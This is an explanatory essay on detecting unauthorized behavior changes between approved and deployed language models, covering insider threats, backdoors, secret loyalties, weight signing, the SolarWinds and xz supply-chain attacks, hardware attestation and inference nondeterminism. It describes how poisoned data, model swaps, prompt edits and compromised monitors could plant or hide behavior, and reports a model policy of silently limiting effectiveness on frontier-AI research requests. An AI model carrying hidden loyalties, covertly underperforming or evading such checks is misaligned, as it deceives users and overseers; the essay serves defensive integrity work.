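# Detecting unauthorized behavior changes between approved and deployed AI model versions

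## What is being compared, and who could change it?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, release them in versions. Before releasing a version, the developer tests its abilities and safety and decides whether to approve it. Users then exchange text with the model through a running service, trusting that the service matches what the developer approved. Detecting unauthorized behavior changes means finding out whether the service behaves differently from the approved model and, if it does, whether anyone entitled to make the change decided to make it.

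Security specialists treat this as a problem of integrity, which they group with confidentiality (keeping secrets) and availability (keeping a system running). In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) define integrity for AI as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise a system's behavior. They think market pressure already addresses availability and confidentiality is getting more attention, but companies and governments give integrity too little.

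### From the training run to the answer

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, plus fixed arithmetic that turns input into output. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, software picks one and appends it, and the arithmetic runs again on the longer text. The logarithm of a token's probability is called its log probability, or logprob. A token with probability 0.5 has a logprob of about −0.69, and a token with probability 1 has a logprob of 0. Logprobs can change while the visible words stay the same, so they can reveal smaller changes than the text can. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) reports that a drift of 0.1 in a logprob changes the probability by roughly 10 percent, enough to flip the choice between two close candidates. One flipped token early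 in an answer can then change everything after it.

Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the developer adjusts them until the model predicts huge quantities of text well. In post-training, the developer adjusts them again so that the model follows instructions, refuses some requests and reasons through problems. Fine-tuning means adjusting existing weights on a smaller, chosen set of examples. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two models whose weights anyone can download, has separate headings for pretraining and post-training. It also has headings for quantization (storing weights in fewer bits to save memory), the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, and the chat format that lays out a conversation.

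The approved version is the exact combination of weights, instructions, settings and serving software that passed the release review. A careful developer keeps a protected, signed copy of that version, called the reference model, for later comparison.

Several steps remain between a model's approval and its use. Engineers may convert the weights into a form that suits particular chips. They then load the weights into serving software, also called an inference engine, which manages memory and processes many requests efficiently. Someone also writes a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's text, and chooses settings such as the temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each token) and the reasoning effort (how long the model works before it answers). Routing software decides which machine, and sometimes which model, handles each request. The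 deployed system that users interact with is the combination of the weights, serving software, system prompt, settings and routing.

Identical weights do not guarantee identical behavior. Pape and colleagues ran five open models through five inference engines and a reference implementation, holding weights, prompts, hardware and decoding settings constant. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, one small reasoning model scored 78.5 percent on the reference implementation and 61.9 percent on an engine named Ollama. The two setups gave different answers to more than 360 of the 1,319 questions. The same model's vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards also varied by 8.9 percentage points with the engine alone. These differences are at the high end of the study's range. A larger model's score on the same math problems varied by less than a tenth of a point. None of the variation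 came from tampering, and Pape and colleagues trace part of it to engine defaults that an operator could correct. OpenAI found enough risk of this kind to publish a guide, *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, for developers who want to test whether a provider runs its open models properly. One difficulty it describes is that a provider has to reproduce the conversation format on which OpenAI trained those models.

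### Five insider routes

An insider is anyone with legitimate access to some part of this path. Banerjee and Aarne's examples are employees recruited by a foreign intelligence service and people motivated by ideology or a grievance. They single out executives, who can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. They also worry about junior researchers, who have hands-on access to data and weights and attract less notice. An outsider with stolen staff credentials can use the same access. An AI agent that a developer uses to write training code could in principle do so too, though Banerjee and Aarne expected this danger in the near future, not at the time of writing. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that a developer's internal models amplify the insider threat and are themselves valuable targets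 for theft or sabotage.

An insider route is a place on the path from training to serving where such a person could alter behavior. There are five.

*Training before approval* covers anything done to the data, the training procedure or the model before the release review. Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main way to attack a model's integrity. Outsiders can try to poison pretraining data, because much of it comes from the public web, but they cannot be sure that their material will survive filtering. Most post-training data is private, so poisoning it generally takes an insider. An insider who can read the filters can prepare data that passes them. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies vet post-training data less strictly. They cite an experiment in which a language model failed to filter out poisoned samples even when told exactly how the poisoning worked.

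*Weights after approval* covers edits to the weights, or their replacement, after the review ends. Banerjee and Aarne consider crude edits a minor concern because they are easy to detect. Setting many weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern, and adding random noise causes a jump in prediction error that stands out against the developer's saved records. They worry more about a model swap, in which someone trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the approved one. Their main defense is to compute a short fingerprint of the weight file, sign it, and check later copies against it. The usefulness of this check depends on exactly what the signature covers. Legitimate conversion for serving also changes the file, so if the developer fingerprinted the weights before quantizing them, the served file won't match even if no one has tampered with it.

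A change to the *prompt or settings* leaves the weights alone but can noticeably alter a model's behavior, even without bad intent. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its programming tool, in March 2026, and users soon complained that it felt less intelligent. In April it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of responses. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3 percent drop on one test for two models. The inference layer beneath the tool was unaffected, so a check on the weights alone would have found nothing wrong. An insider could use the same access for other ends, and xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, blamed unauthorized prompt changes for incidents in 2025. Banerjee and Aarne point out that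 a malicious system prompt could also contain the password for a hidden behavior already present in the weights.

The fourth route, *serving and routing*, covers the inference engine, the compiler, the hardware configuration and the software that distributes requests. Again, the best-documented cases are accidents. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8 percent of that model's requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. During the same weeks, a misconfiguration occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, and a compiler bug could exclude the most probable token from selection. Because routing was "sticky", a user whose request had once reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again,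 so some users were affected repeatedly while others noticed nothing. A deliberate change made through this route could also affect only some users.

Proof that a different model answered a request does not show that the change was unauthorized, because switching models can be official policy. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that when automatic checks flag certain requests, a less capable model answers them, with a notice and a label on the response. Other switches have been harder for users to see. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* announced that suspicious cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.3-Codex would go to GPT-5.2 instead, but at the time only the newest test version of its command-line tool displayed a message about the switch, with other products to follow. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when Claude Code switched from Claude Fable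 5 to another model, it recorded the switch in a separate log event and did not mark the answer, so evaluators had to search their logs to learn which model they had been scoring.

*The checks themselves* (the reference model, the tests and the logs) are the last route. Someone who can replace the reference model can make an altered system match it. Someone with access to the tests can quietly remove a prompt that the system would have failed, and someone with access to the logs can delete the entry that identifies the culprit. These changes don't affect the answers users receive, but they disable the evidence about the other routes. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* makes the same argument about the monitoring models that developers run beside their main ones, because an attacker with access to the training pipeline could compromise the monitor too. The agenda cites an experiment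 in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a safety classifier, with so little loss of robustness that adversarial testing could miss it. It proposes monitoring from an independent source as a remedy.

### What an insider might want the model to do

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or wasteful of computing power. Subversion embeds behavior in the model that serves the attacker.

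They consider sabotage relatively easy to catch because benchmarks measure what it damages. That seems right for severe damage but optimistic for mild damage. The Claude incidents were accidental, but their effects were like those of mild sabotage. In both years, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the first complaints from ordinary variation in user feedback, and its evaluations at first failed to reproduce the problem.

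Systematic political bias is among the more visible forms of subversion. It affects answers broadly, so evaluators can find it by asking repeatedly about sensitive subjects. Banerjee and Aarne concede that people disagree about what neutral answers would look like. Comparing versions partly avoids this disagreement, because the comparison only has to show that the answers have changed.

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a phrase, a random string, or a clue in the context, such as signs that the model is working on government software. Backdoors are harder to detect because the model behaves normally without the trigger, and ordinary tests rarely contain it.

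Secret loyalties, hidden dispositions to advance the interests of a particular person or group, are at the far end. Banerjee and Aarne describe a sophisticated form that needs no trigger, in which the model looks for opportunities by itself across many situations and avoids detection. They thought the models of early 2026 could not do this but expected later ones to manage it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* uses the term more broadly and sorts cases by how widely the loyalty activates, from a single password to every conversation, and by the range of actions it produces, from one fixed output to whatever the model judges most useful to its beneficiary. Under that definition, a loyalty can also be a backdoor if a narrow trigger controls it. How widely a loyalty activates matters for detection because one that is always active leaves traces in ordinary conversations, however faint,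 while a triggered one may leave none.

### Three separate questions

An investigator has to ask whether anything changed, what changed, and whether the change was authorized. The answers call for different evidence.

Detecting a change takes two sets of outputs, or two files, and a rule for deciding whether they differ by more than chance. A difference in outputs rarely shows what changed, because a new prompt, a different engine and altered weights can all produce worse answers. For example, in the spring of 2026 three changes to Claude Code affected different groups of users on different schedules, and together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March and fixed the last of the three problems on April 20.

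Whether a model is authorized depends on who approved what, not on the model itself, so the same weight file can be legitimate on one server and illegitimate on another. The evidence of authorization is in records, which is why Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorize each deployment and want logs to state who approved it, what testing was done, and the intended behavior.

The note about intended behavior is needed because a change can go through the approval process and still do something nobody approved. One change to Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning from a session once, after an hour of inactivity, but a bug made it clear the reasoning on every later turn. The change was procedurally authorized, having passed human and automated code review and several kinds of tests. In the opposite case, an executive uses genuine authority to push a hidden change through. The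 paperwork is then in order, and whether the change is authorized depends on whether the rules let one person make that decision alone.

These distinctions are even harder to draw from outside the company. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. As Willison (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic wrote in the model's system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) that the model would detect requests aimed at developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. After an outcry, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the restriction visible. A researcher who had noticed strangely weak answers on that subject would have found a real restriction, but one the company had approved. The researcher could not have determined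 from the answers alone whether a policy or a rogue employee was responsible.

### When the reference model already contains the behavior

Suppose an insider plants a backdoor through training before approval, and the release review misses it. The developer then signs the weights and stores a copy as the reference model, so the reference contains the backdoor too.

Write $p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the reference model gives answer $y$ to input $x$, and $p_{\text{dep}}(y \mid x)$ for the same probability in the deployed system. Any comparison of behavior estimates some distance between the two. If nothing has changed since approval, then apart from numerical noise

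$$p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{dep}}(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } y,$$

and "every $x$" includes inputs that contain the trigger. Both copies misbehave in the same way, and the measured distance is zero. More test prompts or better statistics cannot help. Fingerprints fare no better, since the files really are identical. A tester who happened on the trigger might see that the answer was wrong, but that would be a judgment about the answer, and the comparison would contribute nothing to it.

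This case is realistic enough that researchers have built examples of it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models to favor a specific politician under narrow conditions and otherwise behave as standard assistants. Such a model could look normal when it reaches a release review.

A model from before the behavior was planted would in theory be a clean reference, but the planted behavior would be mixed in with thousands of differences from legitimate training, and nobody would have signed off on which differences were right. Banerjee and Aarne note that there is no fixed file to check against during training, because the weights change constantly. Each time a developer approves a new version after an update and makes it the reference, a step called re-baselining, any hidden behavior in that version becomes part of the standard.

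If the deployed model matches the reference, the release review's conclusions therefore apply to what users receive, but they are only as reliable as the review itself. To find a behavior that training introduced before approval, someone has to examine the training data, or examine the model without relying on a comparison to the reference. Banerjee and Aarne consider both kinds of audit badly underdeveloped, and think that probing a model without access to its weights is unlikely to uncover either a backdoor or a sophisticated secret loyalty.

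## What can signatures and reproducible builds prove?

A developer can use cryptography to check that its deployed weights are identical to the approved ones without running either model. Software companies have checked files this way for decades. Yet in 2020 one of them, SolarWinds, shipped malicious code to thousands of customers under its own valid signature. The reasons the signature didn't prevent this apply quite directly to models.

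### Signing a weight file

Suppose the approved weights are a 500-gigabyte file $W$. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number $H(W)$, called its digest. Changing even one bit of the file produces an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same digest. If an engineer computes the digest of the file on a serving machine and it matches the one recorded in the release review, the two files are the same. However, researchers have constructed pairs of different files that share a digest under the older functions MD5 and SHA-1. If the review used one of these functions, an insider could prepare such a pair, submit one file for approval, and later swap in the other.

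A digest doesn't show who recorded it, and someone who can replace the weights may be able to replace the recorded digest as well. Digital signatures deal with this. The developer keeps a private key $sk$, publishes a matching public key $pk$, and computes

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}(H(W)).$$

Anyone who has the file can then check that

$$\text{Verify}_{pk}(H(W), \sigma) = \text{accept}.$$

If $W$ changes, $H(W)$ changes and the check fails. Only someone with $sk$ can make a new $\sigma$ that passes. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with access to the key signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't show who used the key, whether they had permission, or how the model behaves.

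Suppose an insider changes $W$ into $W'$ before the signing step. The signing service computes $H(W')$ and signs it, and every later check of $W'$ succeeds. Neither formula depends on how the file was produced, so the signature proves only that $W'$ is the file the service signed. Developers can reduce this risk by recording the digest of the file the reviewers tested and allowing the signing service to sign only that digest. This prevents an insider from substituting a new file between review and signing, but the service will still sign an altered file if the reviewers tested it and missed the alteration.

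A provenance record is a signed statement of how someone produced a file. For a served model, it could list the digest of the approved checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), the conversion program and its settings, the digest of the result, and the people who approved the release. Banerjee and Aarne would add the training data sources and the evaluation results. Such a record would explain the mismatch that quantization causes, because it links the digest of the served file to that of the approved one. But it is only as trustworthy as the machine that writes it, since a compromised conversion server could list the right inputs, output altered weights and still sign the statement.

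The last tool is a transparency log, a public list of signed statements to which the operator can add entries but from which it can't quietly remove any. Most such logs use a Merkle tree, a structure that Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, describe as cheap and common. For four entries, the operator publishes the root

$$R = H\big(H(H(x_1)\,\|\,H(x_2))\;\|\;H(H(x_3)\,\|\,H(x_4))\big),$$

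where $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. To prove that $x_3$ is in the log, the operator supplies $H(x_4)$ and $H(H(x_1)\,\|\,H(x_2))$, and the checker recomputes $R$. A log with a billion entries needs only about 30 digests per proof. Rewriting an old entry would change the root, and anyone who had saved the earlier root could show that the history no longer matched.

A digest reveals nothing useful about the weights, so a company could log even its secret models. If its serving machines then rejected any file missing from the log, an insider with a stolen signing key would have to publish evidence of the theft to use it. Someone would still have to read the log and recognize an entry that shouldn't be there, because the log proves only that a signature was public by a certain time, not that it was authorized.

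The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a model-signing library in April 2025, and Nvidia began signing the models in its catalog that spring. A large model usually occupies many files, so the library hashes each one, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. By default it uses Sigstore, a free service, so developers don't have to protect a long-lived key. Sigstore checks the signer's identity through an ordinary login, issues a certificate that lasts for minutes, and records the signature in a public log.

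These tools mainly help people who download models. Customers of a closed model receive only its answers, so they have no file to hash. Banerjee and Aarne observe that many of the protections they recommend slow engineers down, which discourages companies from adopting them internally.

### How SolarWinds signed a backdoor

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. Its developers kept the human-readable source code in a repository, and an automated build system compiled it into the program that customers installed. In a December 2020 filing with the US securities regulator, which Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020) reproduces, SolarWinds said that attackers had compromised the build system. The attackers did not alter the repository.

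CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security firm that helped SolarWinds investigate, reconstructs how the attackers inserted a backdoor into Orion. They had installed a tool, also called SUNSPOT, on a build server, where it checked every second for running copies of the Microsoft program that manages compilation. When it found one building Orion, it replaced a single source file, InventoryManager.cs, with a version that contained the backdoor. The compiler read the altered file, and SUNSPOT put the original back when the build finished, so a developer who inspected the file before or after a build would have found nothing wrong. Before the swap, the tool also compared the original's digest with an expected value, probably so that an incompatible file would not break the build and draw attention. The attackers had also suppressed the compiler warnings that their code might have triggered.

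The altered program then went through the normal release process, and SolarWinds signed it. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) dates the signature on one backdoored file to March 24, 2020. The signature was technically valid, and customers who checked it correctly learned that the update came from SolarWinds. A short trial of the software would not have helped them much either, because the backdoor, SUNBURST, stayed dormant for up to two weeks and did not act while certain analysis tools were running.

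SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version of Orion, and estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 customers. The company based that estimate on a sample of network records. Some customers had never installed the download, and others ran it on servers without internet access. The attackers had injected test code into Orion builds in October 2019, months before the real attack.

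FireEye, a SolarWinds customer, discovered the implant after an alert unrelated to software integrity. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that in late November 2020 the alert showed an employee's account registering a second phone for login codes, though the employee had not registered one. Investigators pursued almost every other lead before examining one of FireEye's SolarWinds servers. They then decompiled the whole SolarWinds platform, turning the finished program back into code a specialist could read, and found the implant. FireEye informed SolarWinds on December 12, more than eight months after the date on that signature.

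SolarWinds' first fix to its build process, in January 2021, traced each compiled program back to the digests of its source files and compared those digests with the files in the repository. This check would have caught SUNSPOT's swap, unless the attackers also controlled the machine that ran it. The company then began building in three environments with separate credentials, so that an attacker would have to repeat the intrusion in each.

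SolarWinds' *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* (2022) describes the permanent replacement build process. Two systems build the same source in parallel. One is for everyday use, and the other has no internet connection and is accessible to very few people. Each signs a record of every step, and a shared database shows whether a given version of the source produced the same output in both. The machines that perform the steps exist only while a task runs, so an intruder can't remain on them afterward.

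The company also wanted to guard against insiders, so it rejected two popular build services that let developers edit the files defining every build step. In the new system, developers control what they build but not how the system validates it. An AI developer could adopt the same rule to protect its reference model, tests and logs from the engineers whose work these are used to check.

### Comparing independent builds

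SolarWinds' parallel builds are an in-house version of reproducible builds, a practice from open-source software. Independent parties compile the same source with the same tools and compare the results bit by bit. If the results match, anyone who tampered with one build must have tampered with all of them in the same way.

Two builds can fail to match for harmless reasons. Many build tools write the current time into the file, so builds made two minutes apart have different digests even if nobody has tampered with either. SolarWinds strips this information from its Java components, but the Microsoft installers it ships them in can't be reproduced exactly. It therefore compares the components and only records the installer's digest, reasoning that all the code that runs is in the components. This is a sensible compromise, though it leaves the installer itself out of the comparison.

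Matching builds prove that a program corresponds to its source and tools. They can't show that the source is benign, and builds made with the same corrupted compiler will match even though the program is corrupted. "The same source" can also be ambiguous. In the xz case, the release tarballs contained a malicious build script that was not in the project's Git repository.

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were using too much processor time, and traced the problem to xz, a compression tool included in most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust and had gained the authority to publish releases. The packages for two releases contained a build script that differed from the public repository and extracted a backdoor from files disguised as test data. Two parties who compiled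 the same package under the same conditions would have obtained the same backdoored program, with matching digests, but comparing the package with the repository would have exposed the extra script. For models, too, the comparison has to start from what the reviewers examined.

### Repeating the work on a model

Some of the path from training to serving fits the reproducible-build pattern well. Take a simple form of quantization that stores each weight $w$ in a group as a 4-bit whole number:

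$$s = \frac{\max |w|}{7}, \qquad q = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right).$$

For the weights 0.70, −0.32 and 0.11, the scale $s$ is 0.1 and the stored numbers are 7, −3 and 1. Two teams that apply this rule to the same checkpoint get the same numbers and, once they remove timestamps and similar details, the same digest. More elaborate methods run sample texts through the model to decide how to round the weights, so the teams would also have to agree on the texts, the random seed and the hardware.

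Conversion takes much less compute than training. A developer could have two groups with separate credentials convert every approved checkpoint, and refuse to serve a file unless both produced the same one. This would catch an alteration made during conversion, the closest equivalent in this field to what SUNSPOT did.

Training is harder to reproduce than a software build. The training data, training program and starting weights correspond to source code, and repeating the "build" takes as much computation as the original run. The repeat rarely produces bit-for-bit identical weights, because tiny rounding errors depend on the order in which the chips add numbers. Banerjee and Aarne point out that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play.

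They suggest making training deterministic, so that others can repeat and audit it, or saving a snapshot at every step. A snapshot might include the weights before and after the step, the gradients (the computed adjustments), the random seeds and the batch of data. They expect snapshots to run into storage limits, and a simple calculation supports this. One copy of a trillion weights at two bytes each takes 2 terabytes, so saving the weights alone at each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes.

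Research on proofs of training tries to get by with less. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues had the trainer save occasional checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. A verifier picks a saved checkpoint $W_t$, repeats the next $k$ steps with the recorded data, and accepts the segment if the result $\hat{W}_{t+k}$ lands close enough to the checkpoint that the trainer saved:

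$$\lVert W_{t+k} - \hat{W}_{t+k} \rVert \le \delta.$$

The scheme needs the tolerance $\delta$ because honest repeats differ, but a forger can exploit it. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), which shares several authors with the original scheme, presents ways to forge a passing record with little compute.

An auditor who could repeat a training run exactly would not need to allow for small numerical differences. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) achieves exact repetition across different types of graphics processor. The method computes at higher precision than the result needs, rounds at fixed points, and records how the trainer rounded ambiguous cases so that the auditor can round them the same way. The largest model trained in the paper had 117 million weights,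 roughly a thousandth of the size of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so the method is still far from working on a frontier training run.

A perfect proof of training would establish that the declared data and procedure produced the model's weights, which would rule out a secret extra round of fine-tuning. But if an insider had put poisoned examples in the declared data, the proof would be valid and the model would still be poisoned. Auditors would at least know which data to search, though the poisoned examples could be hard to find because there may be few of them. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights.

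### Checking the machine that answers

A server can verify a signature when it loads the weights and still give altered answers later if someone who controls the machine changes the weights in memory or replaces the serving software. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to repeat the digest check periodically, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

Hardware attestation is the main candidate for such a channel. As the machine starts, a protected part of the hardware measures each component $c_i$ before it runs and folds the measurement into a running digest:

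$$M_i = H(M_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i)).$$

Software can add to the value $M$ but can't set it back. A remote verifier sends a fresh random number, and the hardware signs that number together with the final $M$, using a key that traces to the manufacturer. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old answer. If the signature is valid and $M$ has the expected value, the verifier has evidence that a genuine machine loaded exactly the listed components.

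Attestation covers only what is measured. Weights often reach a server separately from the software, and unless the software measures them too, an attested machine can serve any model. The system prompt can also be changed undetected unless it is measured. Attesting a machine also doesn't prove that a particular request went there, so the user's encrypted connection has to end inside the attested environment.

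An insider with access to the data center could also forge the signed report by stealing an attestation key. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed how to extract these keys from Intel server processors by tapping the memory bus with inexpensive equipment.

Ribeiro Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, combine attestation with exact reruns. They work for the company that sells the system, so their claims deserve caution. Each request fixes the type of graphics processor, driver, software package, rule for choosing tokens and random seed, so an honest rerun gives the same answer byte for byte. The operator publishes a signed receipt with digests of the request and the answer. For a limited time, anyone can challenge the result, and a committee then reruns the request on attested machines and votes. If fewer than two-thirds of the votes confirm the answer, the operator loses money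 it put up as a deposit.

Most requests are never rerun, which keeps the usual overhead low, but a service that spreads its traffic over several kinds of chip would need a separate reference for each. The scheme also assumes that verifiers holding at least two-thirds of the deposited money are honest and that the attested hardware is sound.

Cryptographic proofs of inference would remove the need to trust the operator's hardware. The service first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to one set of weights. With each answer, it supplies a proof that those weights produced the answer. A zero-knowledge proof keeps the weights secret, which would suit customers of closed models.

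The difficulty is that these proofs take a long time to generate. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) collects measurements from earlier systems. One took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. Another, zkLLM, needed 986 seconds to generate commitments and 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. *DiFR* also repeats an extrapolation that the proving alone would take about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer.

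That extrapolation multiplies the proving time for one pass by 2,000 and is probably too pessimistic. A model can process a finished text in a single pass, so a service could generate its answer normally and then prove one pass over the full text. Even then, proving would take more than 13 minutes for a fairly small model, which is far too slow for a chat service. Karvonen and colleagues gave up on mathematical certainty for this reason, and their method, Token-DiFR, statistically compares the answer with a trusted rerun.

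Baser and colleagues report much lower overhead. On LLaMA2, an open model from Meta, their system adds 0.97 percent to the service's running time and 0.12 percent for the verifier, which needs no graphics processor. The overhead is lower because the system proves only part of the computation. The service commits to its intermediate results, and the verifier requests proofs for the layers that matter most to the output. The verifier therefore has only a chance of catching a wrong answer, and that chance depends on which points it challenges.

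The paper's setup also begins with a trusted party that publishes the model, and the paper states that the commitment checks "do not establish provenance." If that party had published the altered weights $W'$, the service could run them faithfully and pass every check.

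## How much does behavior vary without tampering?

Answers are harder to compare than files, because an unmodified system can answer the same question differently twice. Before a developer can treat a difference between the deployed system and the reference model as evidence of tampering, it has to know how much the approved version's answers vary on their own.

### Deliberate randomness and rounding errors

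Some of the variation is intentional. For each token $i$ that could come next, the model computes a raw score $\ell_i$, called a logit. Most inference engines then add random noise and pick the token with the highest total:

$$t = \arg\max_i \,(\ell_i + T g_i).$$

Here $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is a random draw from a fixed distribution. At temperature 0 the noise term disappears and the engine always takes the top token, a method called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures the same question produces many different answers. The draws come from a seed, so a tester who knows the seed can repeat them. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 percent of a service's and a verifier's tokens matched when the two shared a seed.

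A tester can therefore remove the deliberate randomness by fixing the seed or setting the temperature to 0. The differences that remain are numerical. Computers keep only a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. With three digits,

$$(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000, \qquad 1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010.$$

On the left, 1004 rounds down to 1000 twice, so both fours disappear. On the right, the fours first combine into 8, and 1008 rounds up to 1010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, although the true total was zero. Computing a logit involves many long sums, so adding the terms in a different order can shift it slightly.

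### Why the order changes

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the same question can get slightly different logits mainly because the server processes many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on traffic. When the batch is small, the engine may split one long sum among several cores of the graphics processor (GPU) to keep them busy. When it is large, each core can do a whole sum by itself, which can round the result differently. People often blame the variation on GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but the lab argues that this is mostly wrong for language models, since the same calculation on the same data gives identical bits every time.

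The batch also affects which programs do the arithmetic. An engine has several kernels, small GPU programs that each perform one operation, and it chooses among them partly by the number of tokens in the batch. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that two kernels that compute the same sum can round it differently. The paper also found that how much text the engine reads at once matters. Reading 100 tokens together and then generating 50 one by one groups the numbers differently from reading all 150 together. Changing the type of GPU, or spreading a model over several GPUs, can also change the order of the arithmetic.

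Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive. They contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If two experts have almost equal router scores, a tiny rounding difference can send the token to the other one, which may produce a quite different result. Some of these models also limit how many tokens an expert can take, so other users' text can affect which expert handles a token.

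Thinking Machines Lab measured the combined effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open mixture-of-experts model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

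Most such differences are harmless, but they defeat any test that requires identical text. Xin and colleagues ran the 1,319 GSM8K math problems through one engine at three levels of traffic, using a smaller Qwen model. Traffic alone changed the text of 790 answers and the final result of 33, while accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent. A test for identical text would therefore have flagged more than half the problems on an unaltered system. An accuracy test would have shown almost no change, but it would also miss a lot of real tampering.

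### Removing the numerical noise

A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in an order that depends only on the request. Suppose the model has to combine information from 1,000 earlier tokens. An ordinary kernel might cut them into four pieces of 250, choosing the number of pieces to suit the current load. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of a piece instead, which gives three pieces of 256 and one of 232 whatever the load. With batch-invariant kernels throughout, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical.

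Generating 1,000 short answers with an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the deterministic kernels, and 42 seconds after one improvement to them.

Engine developers adopted the idea quickly, though mostly as an option. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source inference engine, with an average slowdown of 34 percent. The mode did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM, another open-source engine, has a similar mode that is still in beta. It originally required Nvidia's H- or B-series chips. vLLM's current documentation, *Batch Invariance*, adds older Nvidia chips and some from AMD and Intel, and lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and several DeepSeek models as tested.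 *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026), a commentator's technical notes, reports that DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for its V4 model.

The slowdown in a busy service is still a serious objection to deterministic inference. *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding one deterministic request to a batch forced every request in it through the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56 percent. Newer methods appear to slow it down much less. Xin and colleagues measured the built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM at 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token, against 1.04 to 1.17 times for their own system. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch constant instead of changing the arithmetic, and reports 5.4 to 6.9 percent extra delay. The developers measured their own methods, but if these results hold up, the slowdown will soon be a weak reason to avoid deterministic inference.

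With a deterministic engine and a fixed configuration, the noise floor (the difference between two runs of the same approved version) is zero, so even one changed bit shows that something in the system changed. But this guarantee covers only one configuration. Xin and colleagues' system can produce different text after an operator retunes it for new traffic, which is legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical comparison to remain necessary because real services often mix GPU types and engines.

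### Measuring the noise floor

To measure the noise floor, a developer first lists the configurations it considers acceptable, such as two GPU types and two ways of spreading the model over several GPUs. It runs the approved version on each with the same prompts, at quiet and busy times, and scores every run against the reference model. The scores show how far an untampered system can deviate from the reference. The developer then sets an alarm threshold $\tau$ that untampered runs rarely exceed.

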